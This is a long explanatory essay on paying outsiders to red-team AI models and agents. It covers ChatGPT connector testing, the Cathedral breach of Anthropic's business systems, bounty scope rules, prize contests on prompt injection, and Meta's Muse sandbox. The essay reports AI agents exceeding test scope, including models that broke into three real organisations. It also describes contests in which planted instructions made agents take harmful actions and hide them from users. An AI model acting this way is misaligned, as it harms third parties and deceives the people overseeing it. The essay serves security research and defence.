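Google's higher rewards were open to anyone. A company can also pick its testers and agree with them in advance on the target, access and dates, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Fourteen months later, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bounty at the time, and the two companies disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules.

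### Two weeks on ChatGPT's connectors

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document on how they tested it and what risks they found. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes a test of ChatGPT's connectors, the links through which it reads a user's email, files and other accounts. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking the connectors with prompt injection and reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. Before the release, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handled connectors and updated its safeguards. It planned further work on other risks.

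OpenAI did not name the groups, describe the findings or disclose the fee. Outsiders therefore know that the test led to repairs, but not how often the attacks worked, what data they could have taken, or how many of the ten notable problems remained when OpenAI released GPT-5 to the public.

Many tests of prompt injection cover only the model. The tester gives it text containing a planted instruction and checks whether it obeys. The two groups also attacked the software that links the model to a user's accounts, and the safeguards around it. The two kinds of test can give very different results. GPT-5's reasoning version got the best result so far on a benchmark of automated prompt injection attacks run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Anyone who saw only that score could have missed the ten notable problems in the product built on the model.

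TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap a year later. GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed their instructions straight into the chat, but it failed more often when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content, such as a planted email.

The groups did not find everything in their two weeks of testing. Babo reported his email attack on ChatGPT's connected accounts the month after GPT-5's release. The groups may have found a related weakness, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen their 47 findings.

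OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty gives a rough idea of what the findings might have cost. Its top reward for this kind of attack is $7,500, so ten reports would come to at most $75,000. Some of the ten might not have qualified, because the bounty requires an attack to work at least half the time, and OpenAI would probably have paid nothing for most of the other 37. Testers on a fixed fee have no reason to leave out weak findings, which can still show engineers where to look. The groups also got access to the new model before criminals could. Meta later sought the same advantage with a private bounty before it launched its Muse agent.

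The connector test was a small part of OpenAI's outside testing. More than 400 testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, or about 12 hours each. Microsoft's own team of more than 70 specialists tested the model for several weeks and used software to run almost a million hostile conversations. The team's 18 categories of harm included leaks of private information and of hidden reasoning. It rated GPT-5 at least as safe as its predecessor, o3, in most categories, but OpenAI's summary gives no separate result for leaks. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in the result.

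### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave some outsiders longer access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in their reports but cannot block a report. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

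OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An assessor can presumably refuse the delay, but one that depends on OpenAI for access has a reason to agree.

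Access like this could help confirm leaks that outsiders cannot. Unlike Nasr's team, an assessor with the training data in scope could look up a suspicious passage directly, and one with access to the base model could test it for memorized text that alignment later hides.

Bounty hunters work under much tighter terms. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement to join. They then get free use of a copy of Anthropic's latest model with its safeguards, and can earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of harmful biological questions. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to describe a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

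Secrecy is easy to defend here, because a published method for getting dangerous biological information out of Claude might also work on another company's model. But it also means the public learns how well the safeguards work only when Anthropic chooses to publish the results.

### Cathedral in Anthropic's business systems

Anthropic also pays for reports of technical flaws in its own systems, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral shared its results through this bounty programme. Former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company was valued at $1.4 billion and had contracts with at least three federal agencies.

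Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. Cathedral then turned to business software that Anthropic and other companies buy for administration and sales, and its AI agents found a way in through flaws in that software in under 12 hours. Cathedral's 12-hour figure and Anthropic's account can both be right, since the 12 hours appear to cover only the successful run.

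The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article, the agents had reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts for some customers and partners, and basic account records.

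Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, model weights or the code of its AI systems. Lydia Hallie, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, added that payment details were also safe, according to the Korean reporter 김 in *앤스로픽 클로드, 국내 기업 계정 100여개 정보 유출*. Only Anthropic has the logs that could prove this, but press accounts of Cathedral's draft list none of these items among what it reached, and Cathedral had good reason to mention them.

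Cathedral got in on 8 October. Anthropic noticed on 10 October and cut off the access the same day, according to 서 and 최 (2026) in *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고*. Anthropic told the Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The three hosting companies in Moore's experiment did worse, because they learned of the thefts from Dragos. But Anthropic's monitoring caught only part of what Cathedral did, and a thief could copy a great deal in two days. Anthropic turned the affected software off until its suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

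Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems, and exaggerated what the break-in meant for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice among security researchers. These claims don't directly contradict each other, because Cathedral could have looked at very little data and still left some of its activity out of its report. TechRadar could not tell whether Anthropic would pay a bounty.

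Both companies also have money at stake. Cathedral sells security tools and benefits from a dramatic result, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's request and judged that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company takes a risk when it connects outside applications to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

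The break-in also had legal consequences that Anthropic's bounty rules could not waive. Cathedral had reached records of about 100 South Korean business accounts, including names, email addresses, subscription types, and usage and spending figures. South Korean law gives a company 72 hours to report a qualifying leak to the authorities and 72 hours to tell the people affected. Anthropic notified the country's privacy regulator on 31 October, 21 days after it noticed the intrusion, and its customers on 7 November, after 28 days. 서 and 최 (2026) write in *앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고…'72시간 의무' 위반 논란* that each delay could bring a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. They asked Anthropic about the delays and got no answer. The regulator opened a formal investigation on 10 November to establish what happened and whether Anthropic broke the law.

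Cathedral confirmed in writing that it had deleted the data and would not use it again. That makes harm to the Korean customers unlikely, but Anthropic still had to deal with a regulator. If the agents had reached only dummy records, there would have been no customers to notify.

### What permission covers

In the United States and many other countries, entering a computer system without authorization is a crime. A tester acts lawfully because the owner has agreed to the attack, and the programme's rules set the limits of that agreement.

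A company can authorize testing only of what it owns. The software that Cathedral exploited came from outside suppliers, and other companies used it too. Anthropic could allow testers to try to reach its own data through that software, but it could not permit them to reach another customer's data or attack the supplier's servers. Shared software also raises the question of whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues point out that under most reporting systems, the finder has to warn each affected company separately. Eight of the 12 systems they compared coordinate with other organizations. They built a form that can send one report to several developers, incident databases and coordinating bodies.

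Rules that make testers stop when they reach a stranger's data conflict with rewards that rise with the damage a flaw could do. A tester who stops at the first salary record can prove that the flaw exists, but has a weaker case that it exposed the whole payroll. Continuing would strengthen the case, but may break the rules and turn the test into a reportable leak. A company can remove much of the temptation to continue by promising to check its own logs and databases, and to base the reward on everything the flaw could have exposed.

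Time limits apply to the company as well, and the customary 90 days is getting shorter. In November 2026 Anthropic announced shorter limits for flaws that its models find in other organizations' software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Software makers will have 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix the rest, starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027. Anthropic said that fixes no longer move at human speed and that when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will cut its limit from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It applies the same limit to all flaws, arguing that attackers are no more likely to find the severe ones.

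Anthropic's new limits don't cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. A software maker will therefore have 30 days before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw, while a member of Anthropic's jailbreak programme may have to stay silent permanently. Jailbreaks may justify longer secrecy because they may keep working on other models, whereas a software maker can patch its program. That argument is weaker for an ordinary flaw in Anthropic's own software, which Anthropic can patch like any other company.

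In its agreement with testers, the company offers a safe harbour that protects them from lawsuits and protects their accounts. Day to day, the account protection may matter more, because automatic defences cannot distinguish testers from criminals, as Green found. A company that knows which accounts belong to its testers can exempt them from these defences.

The promise covers only testers who follow the rules, so when a company accuses a tester of breaking them, the tester may lose legal protection along with the reward. It also binds only the company that makes it, so a supplier, a customer or a public prosecutor can still act against the tester. Longpre and colleagues highlight child sexual abuse images, which are illegal to hold in some places regardless of intent. A tester could get such an image out of a model by accident, and no company can authorize her to keep it as evidence. Only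 one of the 12 reporting systems gave guidance on this. Three accepted anonymous reports, which protect a tester without any promise from the company but make it hard to pay her.

Permission is harder to enforce when the testers are AI agents. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, began a routine exercise on closed networks built to resemble real ones. On 3 August it told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of the test in some cases. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest a model or models from another laboratory. In a separate exercise, Anthropic's models were supposed to find a secret hidden on a machine in a fictional scenario, but they broke into three real organizations that had not agreed to any test. Two had not noticed, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations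 during testing*. A written scope is enough for a person who wants to be paid and avoid legal trouble, but a company testing with an agent also needs to block the network routes that lead out of scope and record every action.

### Are attackers freer than testers?

Some people object that strict rules restrict testers but not criminals, who ignore the scope, take real data, attack suppliers and never sign a non-disclosure agreement. They argue that testers bound by these rules cannot find the flaws that criminals will find.

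The race model of Gal-Or and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much limits on testing could matter. When five testers race five attackers in the model, the testers have a 50% chance of finding the flaw first. If the rules bar them from half the places where it could be, they keep that 50% chance in the half they may search and have none in the other, so their overall chance falls to 25%. The actual loss depends on how well the company's own engineers cover the forbidden half.

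Cathedral's break-in is good evidence for the objection. Days of work on Anthropic's own software produced nothing, and Cathedral got in through suppliers' software. If every tester had avoided that software, criminals might have been the only outsiders looking at it, and they have access to similar tools. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

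The objection leaves out the restrictions criminals work under. They have to avoid being noticed, cannot ask for documentation or a ready-made account, and risk prison. A tester with permission can run thousands of clumsy, easily noticed attacks in an afternoon. The two groups that attacked ChatGPT's connectors got GPT-5 before its release, when a criminal would have had to steal it.

The rules on personal data also hinder testers little, except when a leak affects customers at random or researchers need a large sample to show that a problem is widespread. In either case, a tester should be able to stop, tell the company and ask for wider permission. The company can then supervise further testing or do it itself.

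A company can give a team like Cathedral's permission to test its systems, as OpenAI has done. On 2 November 2026, a week after the Post's article, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would work alongside its own staff in its next internal security sprint, using OpenAI's models to attack its defences. Under such an arrangement, the two sides can agree in advance which suppliers' software the testers may attack and what happens to any data they reach. OpenAI was still preparing the sprint when it made the announcement, so it had no findings to report.

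An agreed test can fail to show how much a company's monitoring would catch on an ordinary day, because staff who expect an attack watch more closely than usual. Cathedral's entry did show this for Anthropic's monitoring. A company can get the same information from an agreed test if it hides the dates from the people who watch the logs.

Strict rules may be a smaller obstacle than having no rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Within that group of 48, flaws that expose data or break access controls were the most likely to be in scope. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaks 27%, so a company is usually more likely to consider a report of a data leak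 than a report of a jailbreak. Some of these policies have probably changed since the study. OpenAI, for example, opened its safety bounty only in 2026.

The researchers sorted the companies into three groups. Forty-six, mostly model makers, specified which AI reports they wanted. Another 115, mostly makers of AI apps, accepted reports about flaws but did not mention AI. The remaining 103 either rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel. Of these, 96 had no channel, which leaves about seven that had one but rejected AI reports.

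## Prize contests against AI agents

Cathedral's agents reached real customers' records, so Anthropic had to notify a regulator. Prize contest organizers can instead give testers a simulated business to attack, with invented patients and emails, so nobody has to stop when an attack succeeds.

The organizer sets a prize pool and a closing date, and all entrants work at the same time. The prize total stays the same whether entrants succeed ten times or ten thousand times, whereas a bounty program pays for each valid report. Most entrants earn nothing. Checking also costs little, because the organizer wrote the scenarios and knows what counts as a success, as in contests with known answers. Software can therefore judge most attempts immediately, without staff reading reports.

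### Microsoft's email assistant

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest ran from December 2024 to February 2025 for the 2025 SaTML conference. Entrants attacked a simulated assistant that read a user's email and could send messages. They played an outsider who could email the user. They won a level if the assistant did something the user had not asked for. In some levels, the attack also had to get data out of the user's inbox.

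MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes the defences. Each level combined a scenario, a defence and one of two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. One defence looked for planted instructions in the text of each email, and another checked the model's internal state for signs that it had drifted from its task. Others used a second model as a judge, or marked outside text so that the assistant could tell it from instructions. The hardest levels combined all of these defences. Entrants knew which defence they faced and could adapt to it.

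The prize pool was $10,000. In total, 621 people in 224 teams made 370,724 attempts, so Microsoft paid less than three cents in prizes per attempt. The winner, who worked alone, and the runners-up, a team from the security company Trend Micro, each solved 36 levels. Microsoft announced the winners before it had finished analysing the attempts, and gave no overall success rate.

Teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few others solved. The second bonus gave them a reason to try to beat the stronger defences. The winner complained about not being able to read the assistant's replies, because a real attacker would first test an email on their own account.

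A second contest opened on 13 March 2025, with $6,000 for the top three teams. Microsoft reused two scenarios, strengthened the defences and added a blocklist to stop emails that had succeeded in the first contest, along with paraphrases of them. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) later released the attacks as a public dataset in *LLMail-Inject*. Members of three of the four top teams co-wrote that paper, so some entrants gained a publication as well as prize money.

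### A month of attacks on 22 models

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The institute sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. Entrants attacked agents built on 22 models, some of them unreleased, in 44 simulated workplaces. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the entrant had to make it disclose another patient's record.

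Gray Swan gave the models code names taken from stars and constellations, and threatened to disqualify anyone who tried to identify them. This made it harder for entrants to concentrate on a famous product or spread news about an unreleased one. Seven models stayed anonymous even in the published ranking, at their makers' request.

The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* required entrants to write every attack by hand and keep successful ones private until 30 days after the contest. AI judges gave an immediate verdict, and entrants who disagreed could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes. New targets appeared in four waves, each starting on a Saturday, so latecomers could still compete for new prizes. The first three waves lasted a week each and the last about eight and a half days.

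| Prize | Total | How entrants won it |
|---|---|---|
| Most successes | $86,000 | Ranking high in one of the first three waves or over the whole contest |
| Share of the successes | $45,000 | Receiving an equal share of a fixed sum for each success |
| First to succeed | $25,800 | Being first to hit every target in a wave on one model, for $300 a time |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | Finding the most harmless requests that the models refused, for $500 each to 20 people |
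| Newcomers | $5,000 | Being among the first 50 new entrants to succeed, for $100 each |

The contest offered no prize for new methods. Entrants got credit only once for each target on each of the 22 models, but they could earn more by using the same trick on another model.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan paid 161 people, about one entrant in 12, an average of about $1,070. The ten highest-ranked entrants received about $53,700 in total, almost a third of the money. The fourth-place entrant earned the most, $9,262, because other prizes more than made up for the lower rank.

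Few people could live on this prize money. If each attempt took one minute, entrants together worked 30,000 hours for an average of less than $6 an hour. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute, which some may have valued more than the prizes. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer at the games company Blizzard who made about $10,000 in nearly a year of contests on Gray Swan's platform, the Arena. He started because he enjoyed watching models fail.

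Every model failed on every target. Gray Swan (2025) ranked the models by attack success rate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, 1.47% with its reasoning mode on, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, 6.49%. Five entrants tied for first place with 924 successes each. That equals 44 targets on 21 models, so they had apparently succeeded at everything that counted towards the entrants' ranking.

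### How often the agents leaked

Zou and colleagues separated leaks of confidential information from other harms. They also distinguished attacks typed into the chat from instructions planted in outside content, such as a log file.

| Harm | Typed into the chat | Planted in outside content | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
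| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Pursuing a goal that breaks the agent's rules | 7.0% | not tested | 7.0% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

These rates are higher than Gray Swan's because Zou and colleagues divided by the number of user sessions, and a session presumably contained several attempts. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives an overall rate of about 3.4%.

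Leaks were the most common harm, and planted instructions caused them almost four times as often as typed ones. But the two kinds of attack used different scenarios, so some of the gap may exist because planted instructions had easier targets. The leak category also mixes secrets of very different value, from an agent's hidden instructions, for which 0DIN set a price of $100, to the contents of protected databases.

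The medical clerk shows why some of these leaks were so easy. It was instructed to look up only the current user's records, but its lookup tool accepted any patient's number. An ordinary permission check in the tool would have protected the records even if an attacker fooled the model. A company that built its clerk this way would have the same kind of fault that Hodkasia found at Meta AI, and could fix it without changing the model. The contest therefore measures how well models follow rules under attack, though a well-built product would not rely on the model alone.

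### Attacks that stay hidden

Gray Swan's next large contest, late in 2025, focused on planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The organizers wrote 41 scenarios but left four pilot scenarios out of the results. The agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

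To count, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and conceal it from the user. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored how well the agent's final reply hid what had happened. In one scenario, a planted message led a shopping agent to post a one-star review, and the agent then told the user that it had posted the five-star review they had asked for. Seven of the 41 scenarios required only the action.

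The organizers required concealment because people tend to read only an agent's last message. Many products also show a log of what the agent did, but it is often too long and complicated to check.

This rule makes the contest stricter than a test for data leaks needs to be. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger and then admits it, the user can change passwords and warn people, but the stranger still has the list. In most scenarios, the contest would have scored that attack as a failure. The rule greatly lowered the published rates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, but it hid the action only about a quarter of the time, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

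Dziemian and colleagues report rates that combine data theft with harms such as deleted files and unwanted purchases, and they give no separate rate for leaks of confidential information. Agents that used business tools failed most often, at 4.8%, followed by those that operated a computer at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%. The coding scenarios used real transcripts of agents at work, and the researchers suspect that models resist better in situations that resemble their safety training.

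More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific reasoning, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Larger Claude models did resist attacks better than smaller ones. Overall, a model's developer predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

The contest gave attackers some advantages they would rarely have in practice. Entrants could read the whole conversation before planting their text, and they knew which action they had to get the agent to take. The organizers also asked providers to switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models. But entrants got only one turn with the agent, while a real attacker might send a second email that builds on the first.

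A model's published rate also differs from the reliability of any one attack, which is what OpenAI's 50% rule measures. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 is a share of all attempts, including early experiments and ideas that never worked, while a criminal would send only the attack that had worked. When the researchers later reran a sample of successful attacks on the models they had broken, at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. A company that read 0.5% as the chance that a skilled attacker's email would work could badly underestimate its risk.

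### From one model to the next

The researchers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and on two more that had not been in the contest. Three Chinese models and one of Meta's could not process images, so the researchers tested those four only with attacks that did not need images.

Attacks that had beaten the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, often worked on the others too. The sample contained 44 of these attacks, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weak models seem to be vulnerable to simple tricks that stronger ones resist, while an attack that beats a strong model probably exploits a weakness that most models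 share.

An attacker could therefore develop an attack email against the best model available and send it to agents whose underlying model they do not know, without any special access to those agents. A company that buys a cheaper model because few people have attacked it is still exposed to attacks developed against the market leader.

Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in the spring 2025 contest. They selected 4,700 of its successful attacks and tested them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which were not in the contest. With one try per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, they succeeded in close to 100% of scenarios for most models.

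The 2,679 attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This difference probably exaggerates the improvement, because 344 of the attacks came from people who had been attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro and none came from people attacking Gemini 3 Pro.

### What each success cost

The spring 2025 contest paid $171,800 for about 62,000 successes:

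$171,800 ÷ 62,000 = $2.77

The successes look cheap at about $2.80 each. OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for one working attack of this kind. After raising its rewards in 2024, Google paid about $17,100 for each additional severe software flaw.

| Contest | Prize money | Attempts | Prize money per attempt | Successes | Prize money per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first contest | $10,000 | 370,724 | 2.7 cents | Not announced | |
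| Spring 2025 | $171,800 | about 1.8 million | 9.5 cents | about 62,000 | $2.77 |
| Late 2025, hidden attacks | $40,000 | 271,588 | 14.7 cents | 8,648 | $4.63 |

These prices exclude the cost of running the models, building the scenarios and paying the organizers' staff. They also depend on the size of the prize pool, which the organizers fixed before the attacks began. If entrants had succeeded half as often in spring 2025, each success would have cost $5.54, and the sponsors would have paid the same total. In an example from the contest's rules, entrants share $15,000 among 3,000 successes and earn $5 for each.

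The price is low mainly because most of the successes were not separate flaws. The 22 models and 44 scenarios made 968 combinations, with an average of about 64 successes each. Many of these must have been different people getting the same model to make the same mistake. A bounty would have paid only the first person to report each mistake and closed the other reports as duplicates. The prize money comes to about $177 per combination.

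Even the 968 combinations overlap. Zou and colleagues describe one attack that worked across scenarios with little changed except the requested task. It succeeded in 58% of all scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on two other companies' models. In the late 2025 contest, one entrant used nearly identical text for at least 63 successes in 21 scenarios, on nine models. Those successes, all from one idea, cost $292 at the contest's average price. Counting the 63 as a single flaw would be an undercount, though, because each company involved would still have to protect its own models.

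The five groups of near-copies that Dziemian and colleagues found contain only 117 of the 2,679 attacks, or about 4%. Most successful attacks differed in wording, but attacks with different wording can exploit the same weakness. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, such as posing as the user or inventing an emergency. Two of the three most successful strategies were forms of persuasion that other researchers had described long before.

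Successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, and *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that more effort always produced more of them. This does not show that the models have an endless supply of new weaknesses, because an entrant who has found a good template can reuse it in other scenarios, and each success adds to the total. For two of the models, the count rose sharply at about the time entrants found text that worked widely.

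The $2.80 is best understood as the price of one example. A single example is of little use to an engineer, who could block that wording only for a slightly different one to succeed. Thousands of examples show how often a model fails, which kinds of task are riskiest and how it compares with other models. A bounty measures these poorly because it records only the reports people choose to send, so nobody knows how many attempts failed.

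Those measurements rest on a small group of people. In the late 2025 contest, the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes, and a different 50 might have found other attacks and produced different rates. The comparison between models is fair because each model faced roughly the same number of attackers, between 130 and 160 for most.

### Who gets the attacks

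After the spring 2025 contest, the sponsoring companies received all the attacks, which they can use to test their next models and train them to resist. After the following contest, each AI company received only the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. According to Dziemian, withholding the rest from the companies keeps the contest's attacks useful as a test. A company that had trained on all of them could score well without being any safer against new ones.

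A drawback of the narrower sharing is that only Anthropic and the two government institutes would get the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, which are the most likely to work on every model. About half of those attacks also broke weaker models, whose makers would have to wait for someone to rediscover the attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues released much less to the public, sharing the scenarios and judging software but only 95 attacks. All 95 worked on Qwen3 VL and failed on every model whose weights are private, so publishing them gave criminals little help against the most widely used products.

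CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that a government body wants such data because a fixed set of test attacks goes out of date as attackers find new ones and adapt to particular defences. CAISI plans to use the entrants' attacks to improve its security tests and to advise on the design of later contests. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* makes the same case for the Arena and argues that a good score on fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

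Forbes reports that Gray Swan also trains two of its products on attack data from its Arena. Shade is an automated attacker, and Cygnal monitors an AI system and blocks harmful replies and actions. However, the rules of the spring 2025 contest stated that Gray Swan did not train its defences on entrants' attacks. Either the company changed its policy or the promise covered less than entrants would have assumed.

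Gray Swan has other interests in the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are its customers, and it ranks their models. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Entrants are not told the models' names, and government experts handle appeals. Both measures help keep the ranking fair, but outsiders cannot check it against the full data.

### Later rounds and production agents

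Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the American AI company Reflection's first open model, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. By late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported 19 public contests and 8.5 million conversations, which supply the attacks for its published safety tests.

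Reflection's own tests show how much the choice of attacker matters. The company first used a single fixed message that posed as the user. Beam obeyed it in 3.1% of cases on one set of tasks and 3.6% on another. A short passage in Beam's instructions, telling it to ignore commands in outside content, cut these rates to 0.3% and zero. Three of the other models had a rate of zero on at least one set even without that passage. Reflection warns that these results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

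Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, which could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Few individual attempts with planted instructions succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one did. Such a tool can repeat a contest's methods at any time without a prize pool. However, it learned those methods from people, and Gray Swan trained its planted-instruction attacks against Claude models, so the attacks may work less well on other models.

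Reflection then entered Beam in a three-week public challenge on planted instructions, which it co-sponsored with other AI companies. This is probably the contest Gray Swan announced on 20 October 2026, when it relaunched the Arena. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) puts the prize money at $300,000, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* calls it the largest pool so far.

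In this challenge, entrants attack production agents, meaning a model together with the software that runs it and controls its tools. Earlier rounds mostly tested models in simulated environments, with some of the providers' filters switched off. Compared with those rounds, this challenge should favor companies that have focused on permission checks and filters over companies that rely on their model's good judgement. Reflection does not report how Beam fared.

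With defences switched on, each success should cost more than it did in 2025. Sponsors could take a higher price as a sign that the defences work, but only if entrants tried about as hard as before, because the price could also rise if the best 50 attackers spent their time on something else.

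## Meta's Muse agent: a private bounty, then a public one

Entrants in Gray Swan's latest contest attack publicly available agents with their defences switched on, but Meta was paying outsiders to attack its own agent, Muse, before it had any customers. Muse handles email, shopping, travel booking and payments through the accounts a user connects to it. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, and people downloaded it about 2.8 million times in the first two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Downloads later passed 10 million, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages*.

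### Two compartments on one machine

Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The virtual machine stores the user's conversations, files and credentials (the passwords and access tokens for connected accounts).

Meta's engineering post *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes two separate areas on this machine. The first is a container that holds the agent, its tools and the user's working files. It has its own file system but shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Meta assumes that an attacker may take over this area, because the agent has to open web pages and emails that strangers wrote. An attacker with full control of the container should still have only limited rights outside it.

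Meta keeps the more sensitive parts in the second area, including the real credentials, which the agent never sees. Separate models and classifiers check the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch prompt injection. The agent can interact with the outside world only through a gate called Sentinel, which can require the user's approval and which the agent cannot override.

An attacker who fools the model on Muse still has to get the data past Sentinel. The medical clerk in Gray Swan's contest had no such protection, so an attacker who fooled the model could read any patient's record.

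### What Meta offered testers

Meta began with a private bounty and opened it to everyone on launch day. It offered up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. The $130,000 maximum is more than 17 times OpenAI's for a similar attack. Meta's *Payout guidelines*, as they stood before the launch, set the same maximum for taking over someone's Facebook or Instagram account. This is consistent, since an attacker who controls a person's agent can do at least as much harm as one who controls a social media account.

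Meta pays its top reward for breaking out of a user's virtual machine and reaching the company's production systems. Such a flaw might expose millions of people, yet Meta pays only 2.3 times as much for it as for an attack on one person.

Meta says it bases each bounty on the maximum impact it finds in its own investigation. A tester who reaches a stranger's files can therefore stop at once and leave Meta to work out how much the flaw exposed.

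Under the safe harbour, Meta also says it will not take legal action over clear accidental or good-faith violations of the rules. If someone else sues a tester who followed the rules, Meta promises to tell the court or the public that it had authorized the work, which would give the tester useful evidence.

### What $1.2 million bought

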